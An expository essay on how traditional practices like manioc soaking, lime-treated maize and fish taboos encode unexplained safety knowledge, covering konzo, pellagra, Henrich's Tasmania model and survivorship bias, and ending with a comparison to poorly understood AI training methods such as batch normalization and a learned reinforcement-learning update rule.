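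The fish taboos in Fiji are a real example. A woman's yearly risk of poisoning is usually 7.0 per cent, compared with 4.8 per cent in late pregnancy. To detect that difference by counting cases, somebody would need about 1,800 years of women's lives in each group. Each pregnancy contributes only 28 weeks, so the pregnant group alone would take more than 3,000 pregnancies, too many for any villager to have learned the benefit this way.

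Henrich and Henrich had the same difficulty, because their 269 pregnancies include only about 145 years of late pregnancy. At the two rates, we would expect about ten poisonings in that time without the taboo and seven with it, and chance could easily produce that gap. The estimate for breastfeeding is more reliable, since the difference is larger and women spend longer breastfeeding. The people who invented the taboos, though, only had to notice that moray eel sometimes made people ill.

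Copying can also use evidence that is too weak to convince anyone. In the village with two methods, one makes 1 per cent of people ill in each round and the other 2 per cent. If people switch only when they fell ill and the person they happened to look at did not, users of the worse method who look at a user of the better one switch with probability 0.02 × 0.99, or 0.0198. Users of the better method who look at a user of the worse one switch with probability 0.01 × 0.98, or 0.0098. The difference is 0.01, so *s* is exactly the difference between the two risks. The safer method goes from 1 to 99 per cent in about 919 rounds, although nobody counts cases or compares more than two people at a time.

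This is a large part of the reason to trust old practices, since a population can gradually shift to the better method even if no member could detect the difference. However, an advantage of 0.01 is easy to outweigh. If the riskier method saves an hour's work, and this alone makes people 2 percentage points more likely to switch to it than away from it, the riskier method will spread. The arithmetic also holds only if people fall ill soon enough to compare themselves with a neighbour.

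### What a clean record shows

People often defend a practice by pointing out that it has never gone wrong. If each trial has a chance *r* of failure, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *r* gives about 3/*n*, which is a 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate. Three hundred trials without a failure are therefore good evidence that the risk is below 1 per cent, but poor evidence that it is below half a per cent, because a practice with a half per cent risk would have no failures in 300 trials about 22 per cent of the time.

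Traditions look strong by this measure. If 1,000 people have used a technique for 100 years and none has ever had a certain kind of accident, the yearly risk is probably below 3 in 100,000 per person. Few modern products have been tested for that long.

The calculation depends on what counts as a trial, both for a recipe and for a way of training an AI model. A village may have built its houses the same way for 300 years without a collapse, but if the danger is a violent storm and the village has been through ten of them, it has had only ten trials. The upper limit on the chance of collapse in the next storm is then about 26 per cent. Having forty houses in each storm adds little evidence, since houses of the same design on the same hillside tend to stand or fall together.

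The record also includes only failures that people noticed and blamed on the practice, so the rule of 3/*n* would have underestimated the risk of kidney failure from *Aristolochia*.

### How many learners it takes to keep a skill

In the village example, people copied each method perfectly. Real learners make mistakes, and if the mistakes are large enough, a skill can decay even when everyone tries to copy the best person. Henrich (2004) modeled this in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* to explain why isolated populations might lose useful techniques.

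In each generation, *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person. Most of them end up worse than that person, typically by an amount α, which is large for skills that are hard to copy. Their results also vary, by an amount β, so a few learners end up better than their teacher through luck or experiment. The average skill of the population then changes in each generation by

change in average skill = β(ln *N* + 0.577) − α

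The first term is positive because the best of many learners is well above the average, and the gap is likely to be larger when there are more learners. α is subtracted because copies are usually worse than the original. The number 0.577 comes from the bell-like curve with a long upper tail that Henrich used to describe the learners' results.

Setting the change to zero gives the number of learners at which skill neither grows nor decays:

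critical *N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

A skill for which α is five times β needs about 83 learners to be maintained. If α is seven times β, it needs about 620, and if nine times, about 4,550. Each increase of one in the ratio multiplies the number by about 2.7. Below the critical number, the best learner usually falls short of the previous generation's best, so the technique tends to get a little worse with each generation.

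In this model, the skill benefits when learners make different mistakes. Varied mistakes sometimes include a lucky improvement that the next generation can copy, which can't happen if everyone goes wrong in the same way. Similarly, people in the wheel experiments often produced a worse wheel than the one they had inherited before they produced a better one.

### Did Tasmania lose its tools?

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the islanders' whole toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, barbed spears, nets and boomerangs.

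Some of the difference seems to have developed after the separation. At Rocky Cape, a site in Tasmania, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool in layers from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappear at about the same time, and the Tasmanians whom Europeans met refused to eat fish. Over the same period, their stone tools gradually improved.

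The model can produce both trends at once because a smaller population loses only the skills that are hardest to copy. Henrich estimated that Tasmania had about 4,000 people at contact. He excluded children, older people unlikely to learn new techniques, and the sex that did not practise a given craft, which left about 800 learners. By his formula, 800 learners can keep any skill for which α is up to about 7.3 times β. Harder skills would decay, while easier ones could keep improving.

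Henrich also considered the simpler idea that small populations lose tools by chance, as when the few people who make a certain spear happen to have no apprentices. If that were the cause, the useful tools would have returned through reinvention over the following millennia. In his model, a reinvented skill decays again because there are too few learners to maintain it.

Others have suggested that the Tasmanians dropped clothing and fishing for sensible reasons, for instance because grease on the skin gave better protection in their climate. Henrich replied by comparing them with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a colder maritime climate and had bows, sewn skin clothing, fishing nets and barbed spears. The Ona and Yahgan also had at least twice as many people as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with peoples farther north. The comparison is reasonable evidence against the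 climate explanation, but weak evidence that population size was the cause, because the two places differed in many other ways.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the model and the case. They first object that Henrich's result depends on everybody copying the best person. In simulations, the link between population size and skill disappears when learners copy only a parent or the majority, and it holds only within a certain range of population sizes when they copy at random. Several studies of small societies find that children learn mostly from their parents.

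Henrich partly anticipated this by showing that if people sometimes copy the best person and otherwise copy a parent, skill changes more slowly but the critical number stays the same. Vaesen and colleagues also cite work on Siberian hunter-gatherers who learn from their parents and then refine their skills partly by copying people who do well. Assuming that people copy only their parents is therefore too pessimistic, but assuming that they copy the single best person among hundreds is surely too optimistic. If a learner can compare only 20 teachers, having 8,000 other learners on the island instead of 800 does not widen the choice.

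The archaeological objection is stronger. Vaesen and colleagues argue that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians definitely stopped making, and that they are easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After that, the Tasmanians still made woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, mined ochre, and performed long songs and dances, all of which seem harder to learn. If the model were right about Tasmania, the harder skills should have disappeared first.

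Henrich describes the canoes as crude rafts that women sometimes pulled along while swimming, but Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy. Another archaeologist, Everett Bassett, has argued that the fish bones at Rocky Cape came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich answers that seal bones still appear in the record after fish bones disappear, and that his argument doesn't depend on fishing. But if the Tasmanians never fished, they did not lose the skill, and the list of known losses gets shorter.

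Vaesen and colleagues also identified eight studies that compare population size with at least one other possible influence on the complexity of a society's tools. Two supported an effect of population, one covering ten societies in Oceania and the other 45 food-producing societies on several continents. Six did not, and four of those found that only environmental risk mattered. Census figures are a crude measure of how many people learn from one another, so the model could be right and still do badly in such tests, but it would then have little evidence in its favour beyond its plausibility.

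Small groups sometimes lose techniques, as the Polar Inuit lost the kayak when an epidemic killed the people who knew how to make one. The deaths of a few experts are enough to explain such a loss, without assuming a critical population size.

### Failures that leave somebody to learn from them

Fifty villages are about to change how they prepare their staple food, and any new method has a 10 per cent chance of ruining the villages that adopt it. The expected loss is five villages whether each village tries a different method or all fifty adopt the same one.

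If the fifty villages each try a different method, they will almost certainly lose a few villages, with only about a 0.5 per cent chance of losing none, but the chance of losing all fifty is practically zero. The survivors can then avoid the methods that failed and copy the best of the 45 or so that didn't. If all fifty adopt the same method, there is a 90 per cent chance that every village survives and a 10 per cent chance that none does.

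The difference grows with repetition. If the villages jointly adopt a new method in every generation, their chance of surviving 20 generations is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. If they experiment separately, they lose about five villages a generation, and people from the others can resettle the land. Clan extinctions in New Guinea were more frequent than that. At the median rate, fifty clans would lose about eight in a generation, and most members of those eight would survive to tell their relatives what had happened.

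Separate trials also lead to better methods. Suppose harvests from different methods average 100 baskets and typically vary by about 10 either way. The best of 45 surviving methods would then yield about 122 baskets, whereas a single method that everyone adopts untried would yield 100 on average.

A failure is survivable if it leaves enough people, groups or alternatives for others to learn from it and continue. The groups also have to differ, which is easier if they are partly isolated. *Transmission coupling mechanisms* (Boyd and Richerson, 2010) discusses how partly separate groups can settle on different practices, and how a practice can spread if the groups that follow it die out less often. Failures must also stay where they happen. If one village's new food store breeds rats, they may infest the forty-nine more cautious villages around it.

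Complete isolation is harmful too, because villages that never hear from one another cannot copy a good method or learn to avoid a bad one. If Henrich's model is even roughly right, 800 learners who learn from one another can also keep much harder skills than fifty isolated villages of 16 learners each. By his formula, the isolated villages would lose any skill for which α is more than about 3.3 times β, while the group of 800 would lose only those for which it is more than about 7.3 times β. People need enough contact to learn from each other's results, but not so much that they all change at once.

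How much contact is too much depends on how long the harm takes to appear. Suppose 1 per cent of people use a new practice that has an obvious benefit but causes a fatal disease twenty years later. If people copy every year with an advantage of 0.05, about 3 per cent will be using it when the first users fall ill, and everyone else can still avoid it. With an advantage of 0.5, 99 per cent will have adopted it two years before anyone falls ill. Faster copying spreads good practices sooner, but it also leaves fewer non-users to compare with users.

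### The groups nobody can study

Anthropologists describe the traditions of groups that lasted long enough for someone to visit them. Suppose 100 groups adopted the same risky practice, it ruined 30 of them, and the ruined groups left no trace. An anthropologist who arrives later finds 70 groups using it and doing well. With 70 successes and no failures, the rule for a clean record would put the chance of failure below about 4 per cent, when it was really 30 per cent. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a risk only from the cases that came through it.

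The bias matters less to someone joining one of the 70 groups, because a practice that has served the group for centuries is probably safe for people who live as its members do. But the record of survivors leaves out how many attempts ended badly, and so how dangerous it is to adopt an unexplained practice that nobody has tried before. The examples that writers on cultural evolution favor, such as manioc bread, alkali-treated maize and the kayak, come from the same biased record and were chosen because they worked.

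Failures get into the record when outsiders or survivors can report them. Search parties went looking for Franklin's men, who had left graves, and displaced clan members in New Guinea could tell ethnographers which clan they had belonged to. Archaeologists can also find abandoned settlements, but they can seldom tell which of the inhabitants' habits was to blame.

Surviving groups also keep harmful customs. The anthropologist Robert Edgerton argued in *Sick Societies* (1992) that his colleagues too readily assumed that any long-lived custom must serve some purpose. He collected customs that damaged people's health or happiness but lasted for generations. Tasmania was one of his cases, so the archaeologists' doubts about it apply to his argument too, but he had many others.

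Foot-binding in China is a well-known custom of this kind. It visibly crippled women for most of a thousand years. Families kept doing it because a girl with unbound feet might not find a husband, and that penalty outweighed the harm. Selection between groups didn't work against the custom because it didn't threaten the population's survival, and comparison within groups didn't because neighbouring families did the same. When campaigners in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries persuaded families to give it up together, the custom collapsed in many places within about a generation.

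Among the Fore people of highland New Guinea, women and children ate the bodies of dead relatives at funerals, and some caught kuru, a fatal brain disease, from this. Symptoms could take more than ten years to appear, and the Fore blamed sorcerers. Kuru killed more than 2,000 people and left some villages with few young women, but the Fore survived as a people. They stopped the practice in the 1950s under pressure from the Australian administration, before scientists had worked out how the disease spread.

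## What happens when a tradition meets new conditions

A practice's long safe record is evidence only about the conditions in which people have used it. Someone who understands a technique can sometimes foresee where it will fail. For example, a cook who knows that grating manioc brings an enzyme into contact with the poison can work out that a more poisonous root may need to rest longer. A cook who has only the recipe does not know which steps matter or which roots it is safe for, so she has no reason to expect trouble until people fall ill.

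Manioc and maize are American crops that became staples on other continents, where farmers adopted the plants without all the processing methods their first growers used. Parts of Africa that relied on manioc later suffered outbreaks of paralysis, and people who relied on maize in Europe and the American South suffered pellagra.

### Manioc in Africa

People in Amazonia domesticated manioc perhaps 8,000 years ago, and it reached Africa a little over 400 years ago. The knowledge of how to process it probably did not arrive intact, but African farmers developed effective methods of their own. Many women in Central Africa soak the roots rather than grate them, leaving them in ponds or rivers for several days until fermentation softens the flesh and breaks the cells open. They then dry the roots, pound them into flour and stir it into boiling water to make a stiff porridge called fufu. Many farmers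 prefer bitter varieties because animals and thieves are less likely to take them.

Konzo is a permanent leg paralysis linked to cyanide in the diet. It sets in suddenly, usually in less than a week. The review *Konzo* (Nzwalo and Cliff, 2011) describes the typical victims as women of childbearing age and children over three who have lived for weeks on poorly processed bitter manioc and very little protein. Researchers had published 6,788 cases by 2009, all in Africa. The true number is probably much higher, since an unofficial estimate put the total in the Democratic Republic of Congo alone at 100,000 in 2000. During a drought in northern Mozambique in 1981, more than 1,000 people developed the disease. Health workers first suspected a virus, and learned the size of the outbreak only after searching remote villages for two months.

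Hungry or hard-pressed families shorten the processing, drought makes the roots more poisonous, and a poor diet leaves the body less able to detoxify the remaining cyanide. These causes often occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

### Shortcuts on the road to Kinshasa

Tylleskär, Banea and colleagues surveyed 6,764 people in the Bandundu region of what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo and found 134 who had developed konzo, 24 of whom had since died (*Epidemiological evidence from Zaire for a dietary etiology of konzo*, 1991). The yearly outbreaks had begun in 1974, when a new tarmac road to the capital, Kinshasa, made manioc the region's main cash crop.

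For *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, Banea, Poulter and Rosling interviewed women in the villages in 1989 to learn what had changed. Women had once soaked their cassava roots for four or five nights. The traders who came with lorries asked for whole dried roots soaked for only two or three, because well-soaked roots crumbled on the journey. Many women then cut the time further to sell more while prices were good. In individual interviews, 47 of 50 women said they soaked roots for their own families for three nights. But in group discussions, women said that most families often ate the short-soaked roots meant for sale during the dry season.

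Bas-Zaire, a neighbouring region, had supplied Kinshasa with manioc for decades without shortcuts or konzo. Nearly all the women interviewed there had a rule about the minimum number of days for soaking. No woman in Bandundu mentioned such a rule, and the women there judged by signs such as floating roots and bubbles. The staple food in Bas-Zaire was *chikwangue*, a steamed manioc loaf that cooks can make only from soft, well-soaked roots. Cutting two nights of soaking would therefore have spoiled the meal, whereas cooks in Bandundu could still make fufu. The texture of the loaf may have kept people safe in Bas-Zaire, much as the taste of sourdough may keep Tukanoan women resting their dough. However, Bas-Zaire was also less poor and sold its manioc at a better price, so the loaf may explain only part of the difference.

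Banea and his co-authors also tested three shortcuts. Two local women made flour from roots of the most bitter variety in a konzo-affected village, and the researchers measured the cyanide in 15 samples from each method. The figures are in milligrams of cyanide per kilogram of dry flour, and the recommended limit is 10.

| Shortcut | Cyanide as linamarin and similar compounds | Cyanide as cyanohydrins | Total, including free cyanide |
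|---|---|---|---|
| One night's soaking, whole roots dried for four days | 11 | 95 | 115 |
| One night's soaking, roots pounded and dried until sunset | 1 | 19 | 26 |
| Two nights' soaking, roots pounded and dried for eight hours | 179 | 3 | 185 |

The researchers expected longer soaking and drying to leave less poison, but the pounded roots held seven times as much after two nights as after one. They think this is because pounding speeds up the breakdown of linamarin, but the reaction nearly stops once the pulp is dry. After two nights the roots were soft enough for the women to squeeze out most of the water, so the pieces dried before the enzyme had finished. After one night the pieces stayed damp and the reaction continued. The whole roots also stayed damp, which gave the enzyme time to work, but the cyanohydrins it produced break down slowly in damp, acidic flour.

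A woman who gave her pounded roots an extra night to be safe could therefore have made them much more dangerous. She could not have noticed, because the most poisonous flour was also the driest and the easiest to pound and sieve. Roots from one harvest cannot show how often this happens, but they show that someone who shortens a recipe nobody understands cannot assume that a small change will do little harm.

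### When the usual method is no longer enough

In a drought, manioc plants produce more cyanogens, so a family can follow every step of the recipe and still eat too much cyanide. Suppose the recipe removes 95 per cent of the poison. A root with 200 milligrams per kilogram ends up with 10, but a root with 600 ends up with 30. The raw root may taste more bitter than usual, but a cook who knows only the steps does not know how to adjust them.

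Flour from markets in northern Mozambique contained about 40 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram in an ordinary year and 100 to 200 in a drought year. We can't attribute this whole rise to the plants, because in a drought people also shorten the processing and eat more bitter manioc. According to *Mantakassa* (1984), a report by Mozambique's Ministry of Health on the 1981 epidemic, the drought had exhausted every food except manioc, especially the bitter varieties. To isolate drought's effect on the plants, researchers would have to process the same varieties in the same way in wet and dry years.

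### Why neighbours can eat the same poison and stay well

The body uses sulphur to turn cyanide into thiocyanate, which leaves in the urine, but manioc roots supply little sulphur. In Mozambique, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Tanzania, researchers found people who had almost no konzo, although they lived about five kilometres from a badly affected community and belonged to the same ethnic group. Banea, Bradbury and colleagues (2015), in *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC*, attribute this to their eating fish from the sea or Lake Victoria and animals from the forest. Because the neighbouring communities shared a culture, they probably processed manioc in the same way, so the comparison points towards diet.

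Baguma, Malembaka and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis*, compared cyanide exposure and malnutrition in 11 young konzo patients and in pupils from three areas of eastern Congo. Nine of the 11 patients had signs of high cyanide exposure, but so did half the healthy pupils from the same district and 63 per cent of those on Idjwi, an island in Lake Kivu where nobody has reported konzo. Malnutrition distinguished the patients more clearly, affecting nine of the 11 but only 30 per cent of the healthy pupils from their own district and 26 per cent of those on Idjwi. The evidence is limited because there were so few patients and their data came from surveys made about ten years before the pupils were measured. Some of the malnutrition could also be a result of the disease, since a child who can hardly walk may eat less.

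Banea and Bradbury's team tried to combine the two influences in a formula. If *T* is the percentage of schoolchildren with high thiocyanate in their urine and *M* is a percentage for malnutrition, the percentage of villagers with konzo is

*K* = 0.06*T* + 0.035*M*

The formula fits five of the six villages reasonably well. In the sixth, Mutombo, it predicts 5.3 per cent and the real figure was 2.0, perhaps because Mutombo had a health centre and clean water. The formula is weak evidence, since the team fitted two constants to only six villages and measured malnutrition only in households that already had a konzo patient. Because it adds the two terms, it also implies that cyanide alone could cause konzo in well-fed people, which the researchers do not believe. They say the formula does not apply where either percentage is zero. A version that multiplied *T* by *M* would have matched their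 view better, but it fitted the data less well.

### Hunger and ignorance

The women in Bandundu knew how long their mothers had soaked the roots, so ignorance of the method cannot explain the outbreaks there. They also knew that short-soaked roots could cause dizziness, headaches and vomiting within hours, but they accepted the risk because they needed the money. The researchers suggest that advice there could be as simple as "Stick to grandmother's methods." Families can follow that advice only if they can afford to soak the roots for longer.

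Hunger had a similar effect in Mozambique at the end of the civil war. People who returned home in 1992 had no seed or tools, or received them too late to plant anything but manioc, according to ENN's *Konzo Associated with War in Mozambique*. The next year they harvested early, and they often peeled, pounded, dried and ate the roots on the same day. In northern Tanzania, Mlingi, Assey and colleagues found that food shortages had led people to process manioc for less time, both in a village with konzo and in an unaffected one nearby (*Determinants of cyanide exposure from cassava in a konzo-affected population*, 1993). The affected village also traded heavily in manioc, which shortened the processing further.

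Ignorance probably contributed in a different way. A woman in Bandundu could weigh a night of vomiting against the price of a sack of roots because she knew about both. She could not weigh the risk of paralysis until somebody connected it with the roots, which health workers had done by the time of the interviews. The disease's name, *konzo*, suggests how people explained it before then. A *konzo* was a charm that hunters used with traps to weaken an animal's legs, and people believed that sorcery or misuse of the charm caused the paralysis. Her inherited method had protected her family from paralysis without identifying the danger, so she could not know the full risk when she shortened it.

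Lack of knowledge matters more where farmers have recently adopted bitter manioc varieties and have no inherited method to return to. Even there, hunger can be why they adopted the crop, since manioc survives on dry, exhausted soil where other staples fail.

### Maize without the lime

Mesoamerican cooks boil maize in water with lime, steep it, wash it and grind it into dough. Like the Navajo elders' juniper ash, the lime frees niacin, which in untreated maize is mostly bound to larger molecules that people cannot digest. The body can also make niacin from the amino acid tryptophan, but maize contains little of that. Too little niacin causes pellagra, which brings a rash, diarrhoea, dementia and often death.

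The early cooks may well have chosen lime for texture. It loosens the tough hulls and makes a dough that holds together, and a cook can feel the difference the same day. FAO's *Processing of whole maize* reports that cooks use less lime and boil for less time when the grain is freshly harvested, and use more lime and boil for longer when it is old and dry, which makes sense if they want soft maize. The process also removes about 15 per cent of the grain's dry matter, so a poor family that saw no benefit in it would have had good reason to stop. Pellagra takes months to develop, so cooks probably did not learn to use lime by noticing that it prevented the disease.

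Texture can explain why individual cooks kept using lime, but it does not rule out selection between groups. Communities that depended on maize and left out the lime would have been sicker, and may have shrunk or copied healthier neighbours. Builders in the region also used lime, so cooks may have had it available before they needed it for maize. No evidence survives of what the first cooks noticed.

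Europeans left out the lime. If its only purpose was to soften the grain, they had no apparent need for it, because they could grind dry maize into meal and boil the meal into porridge. The medical history *Pellagra* recounts that the disease became endemic and deadly in some provinces of the Austrian Empire, where physicians described it about 250 years ago. Settlers in the American South also ate most of their maize as untreated meal. Pellagra became an epidemic there in 1906, and by 1940 it had affected about three million Americans and killed about 100,000.

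### Goldberger's prison farm

Many American doctors thought pellagra was infectious, because it was common in crowded asylums, prisons and orphanages. A 1912 study of a mill village in South Carolina supported this view, according to Nautilus' *The Forgotten Epidemic Born Out of Poverty*. But *Prevention and Control Strategies for Non-Communicable Disease* notes that researchers had failed to infect animals or human volunteers with material from patients. When Joseph Goldberger of the US Public Health Service took over the investigation in 1914, he noticed that staff did not get pellagra even in the worst institutions. They lived near the patients but ate better food.

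Goldberger first tried to prevent the disease at two orphanages, which had recorded 79 and 130 cases by September 1914. He left their poor hygiene as it was and had them serve more milk, eggs, beans and peas. The children recovered, and healthy children stayed well. But the James Lind Library, a collection on the history of fair tests in medicine, points out that he also cut down the maize, so the trial could not show whether the added foods or the smaller share of maize had helped.

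Goldberger and his colleague G. A. Wheeler then tried to cause pellagra in healthy men. The governor of Mississippi offered pardons to prisoners on a state farm that had no known history of the disease, and eleven took part. Doctors observed the men from 4 February 1915 and put them on a restricted diet on 9 April. They had plenty to eat, including biscuits, fried mush, grits, cornbread, syrup, rice, cabbage and sweet potatoes, but no meat, milk, eggs, beans or peas. Otherwise they lived and worked like the other prisoners. The doctors also observed 20 other convicts for comparison.

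The characteristic rash first appeared on 12 September, about five months into the diet. According to *Public Health Service Discovers Cause and Cure of Pellagra* (1915), six of the eleven men developed the disease, outside specialists confirmed the diagnosis, and nobody else in the camp fell ill. If the diet had made no difference, the chance of all six cases among these 31 men falling on the eleven volunteers would have been about one in 1,600. The men were not a random sample of the prisoners, but nothing else about their lives is likely to explain the result. Few ethics committees today would allow doctors to offer prisoners a pardon for risking a fatal disease.

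The experiment showed the diet's effect but did not identify the missing substance. In its announcement, the government blamed too little protein, which was partly right because the foods Goldberger had removed supply niacin and tryptophan. The experiment did not test lime-treated maize, so it could not have led anyone to the Mesoamerican remedy.

### What understanding added

In 1937 Conrad Elvehjem's laboratory in Wisconsin cured the canine form of pellagra with niacin, and doctors soon gave niacin to patients. Goldberger's result had pointed to milk, meat and beans, but now a cheap vitamin was enough, and American millers were adding it to flour within a few years.

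Knowledge of the chemistry led to a new final step in the traditional recipe for manioc (cassava). Poorly processed flour still contains both linamarin and its enzyme, and adding water restarts the reaction that releases hydrogen cyanide. In *Reduction of cyanide content of cassava flour in Mozambique*, Cumbana, Mirione and colleagues (2007) wetted five-gram samples of flour for five hours at 30 °C, and on average 16.7 per cent of the cyanide remained. When they tried 500 grams, more remained, because hydrogen cyanide built up inside the damp mass, made it more acidic and slowed the enzyme. They solved this by spreading the flour in a layer about half a centimetre thick so that the gas could escape.

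The chemistry explains why a cook should not skip spreading the flour, even though the step seems minor. It also shows the method's limits. At the laboratory rate, the cyanide in an ordinary flour would fall from 43 milligrams per kilogram to about 7, which is below the recommended limit. In a drought-year flour, it would fall only from 200 to about 33, still above the limit. Someone who knows these numbers can see the problem before anyone eats the flour.

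In the villages, a woman puts cassava flour in a basin and marks its level. She stirs in water, and the flour sinks, then rises. She stops when it is back at the mark. She spreads it on a mat in a layer no more than a centimetre thick, leaves it for two hours in the sun or five in the shade, and cooks it as usual. The first village trial, which Banea, Nahimana and colleagues describe in *Control of konzo in DRC using the wetting method on cassava flour*, lasted a year and a half in Kay Kalenge. Cyanide in the flour fell below 10 milligrams per kilogram. Of 100 schoolchildren tested, 26 had high thiocyanate levels at the start and none did at the end. Nobody developed konzo, even in the two dry seasons, when it usually peaks.

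Trainers then took the method to the six villages of the konzo formula, which had 4,588 inhabitants and 144 konzo cases. They taught 10 to 12 leading women in each village, and each of these women taught 10 to 15 others. Between September 2013 and July 2014 the average cyanide content fell from 19–41 milligrams per kilogram, depending on the village, to 8–12, and the researchers found no new cases. By the end, 68 to 94 per cent of families were using the method regularly, depending on the village.

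The fall in cyanide is convincing because the team measured it directly. The evidence on konzo is weaker because the trial had no comparison villages. It also began in the worst year on record, with 29 new cases, so numbers would probably have dropped anyway. In Kahemba, another part of Bandundu, cases fell from 2,046 to 339 in a single year, and health workers there did not attribute the drop to the wetting method. Still, the team found no new cases in any village after the large drop in cyanide, as we would expect if the method works.

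Scientists designed this method without fully understanding konzo. Nzwalo and Cliff list cyanide, linamarin, cyanohydrin and cyanate among the compounds that might damage the nerves, and no one has settled which of them does. Removing the linamarin before the meal reduces all of them. Taste may help the method last, because women in Kay Kalenge found that fufu from wetted flour tasted better and kept longer. Their daughters could keep wetting the flour for the flavour after everyone has forgotten about the cyanide, and the step would then be as opaque as the Tukanoans' two-day rest.

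### When people know but cannot act

Hans Rosling, the Swedish doctor who helped trace konzo to manioc, objected to calling manioc its cause. He told WFSU (2017), an American public broadcaster, "If you do not find the true cause, you do not act correctly." He had in mind causes such as poverty, conflict and bad roads.

Poverty also limited what Goldberger's discovery could achieve. At a meeting of southern doctors in 1915, a colleague read out the diet that had produced pellagra and remarked that it was almost exactly what every poor person in the South ate. *Scintillations from the Pellagra Symposium* (1915) reports that many of the doctors were not persuaded that a better diet was a certain cure. But persuading them would not have given the poor milk. In the Mississippi Delta, cotton took up the land, and *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia* describes how this kept the poor on a diet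 of salt pork, corn meal and cane syrup. The epidemic continued for another quarter of a century.

Kahemba had its worst konzo outbreak in 2009, despite a national programme against the disease and almost thirty years after researchers in Mozambique had linked it to cyanide. A border conflict had cut off food supplies from Angola, according to *Persistance des épidémies de konzo à Kahemba, République Démocratique du Congo* (Okitundu Luwa E-Andjafono, Bumoko Makila-Mabe and colleagues, 2014). The researchers compared the households of 123 children with konzo and 87 without, and found that the affected families had less and poorer food. Many people still blamed sorcery and accused some village chiefs of causing the disease. Traditional healers recommended protein-rich food, but some forbade eggs, crickets, grasshoppers or mushrooms, which would have supplied protein.

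Better knowledge might have removed those prohibitions, but it could not have reopened the border. The wetting method is useful partly because a poor family can do it with a basin, a mat and a few hours. Even so, the programme in the six villages cost about $16 per person, and a household living on donations could not have paid most of that.

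## How AI systems design training methods, and what people understand of them

Like cooks who rest manioc dough for two days without knowing why it works, people who build AI models use methods that improve results for reasons nobody has established. They adopted some of these methods well before AI systems could propose any. AI systems now find training methods through several kinds of search, and how much people can explain about a method depends heavily on the kind of search that found it.

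### Batch normalization and the charge of alchemy

A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, passes each input through many layers of simple arithmetic, using numbers called weights that are adjusted during training. In *Batch Normalization* (2015), Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google proposed an extra step between layers. For each batch of examples, the step shifts and rescales every signal to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then applies a new scale and offset that the network learns. An image-recognition network with this step matched the original network's accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. Within a few years, most designers of image networks were using it.

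Ioffe and Szegedy also argued that their step helped by steadying the signals that reach the later layers. These signals keep shifting as training changes the early layers, so the later layers have to keep readjusting. Ioffe and Szegedy called this shifting "internal covariate shift".

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Shibani Santurkar, Dimitris Tsipras, Andrew Ilyas and Aleksander Mądry tested the claim that batch normalization works by steadying the signals each layer receives. They added random noise after each normalization step and kept changing the noise's average and spread, which made the signals unsteady again. The networks still trained about as well as ordinary batch-normalized ones, and better than networks without normalization. The researchers proposed instead that normalization makes a network's error change more smoothly as its weights change, so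 that a small adjustment that looks like an improvement more often turns out to be one. Others have since proposed further explanations. The experiment cast doubt on the mechanism but not on the results, so engineers had no reason to stop using the method.

The argument over such methods had become public in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at the field's main conference for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. In a speech the two had prepared together, he said that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemy had often worked, producing glass, dyes and medicines, but said that alchemists had also believed leeches could cure diseases. He gave batch normalization as an example of a method that everybody used though nobody had established the accepted explanation of why it worked. This worried him because machine learning systems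 had begun to affect health care and public debate, and he asked for more simple experiments that isolate one cause at a time.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied online that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He argued that in engineering the invention usually comes before the theory. People used telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He added that researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, even though they worked, because theory could not guarantee that they would.

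LeCun's examples are good evidence that researchers shouldn't reject a useful method just because it lacks a theory. But they don't address Rahimi's complaint that researchers were neglecting simple experiments. The noise test was such an experiment, and it appeared only after the method had been in wide use for three years.

### An update rule made of network weights

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, such as points in a video game. An update rule determines how the agent's weights change in response to its experience. Human researchers write such rules as equations. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a computer learn one instead.

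Their rule is a neural network, which they call the meta-network. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, compares it to a teacher. It takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should move towards. The meta-network starts with random weights, so these targets are useless at first. Many agents learn from it, each in its own game. The system measures how well the agents do, calculates which small change to the meta-network's weights would have improved their results, makes that change and repeats the process.

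This search gradually adjusts a single rule, whereas a village chooses among rival recipes. The search produces a long list of numbers. The researchers chose the games and the measure of success, and they judge the result mainly by its scores.

Oh and colleagues first ran the process on 57 Atari games. They then tested the resulting rule, Disco57, on two other collections of games without adjusting it further. A later version, Disco103, learned from all three collections. They tried both versions on games that neither had learned from, including the survival game Crafter and the puzzle game Sokoban. They report that the rule beat many human-designed rules or was competitive with the best of them, and that it improved as they added more games and more varied ones. It also worked for agents much larger than those used in the search.

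Oh and colleagues also tried to find out what the rule does. Besides the usual predictions, each agent makes extra ones to which the designers gave no meaning, so the rule determines what they come to represent. The team found that these predictions carried information about events some way ahead, such as large rewards, and about how undecided the agent would be among its possible actions. Like the Hadza bow-makers, the researchers have a partial understanding. They know some of the information that the rule uses, but not why using it this way makes agents learn faster.

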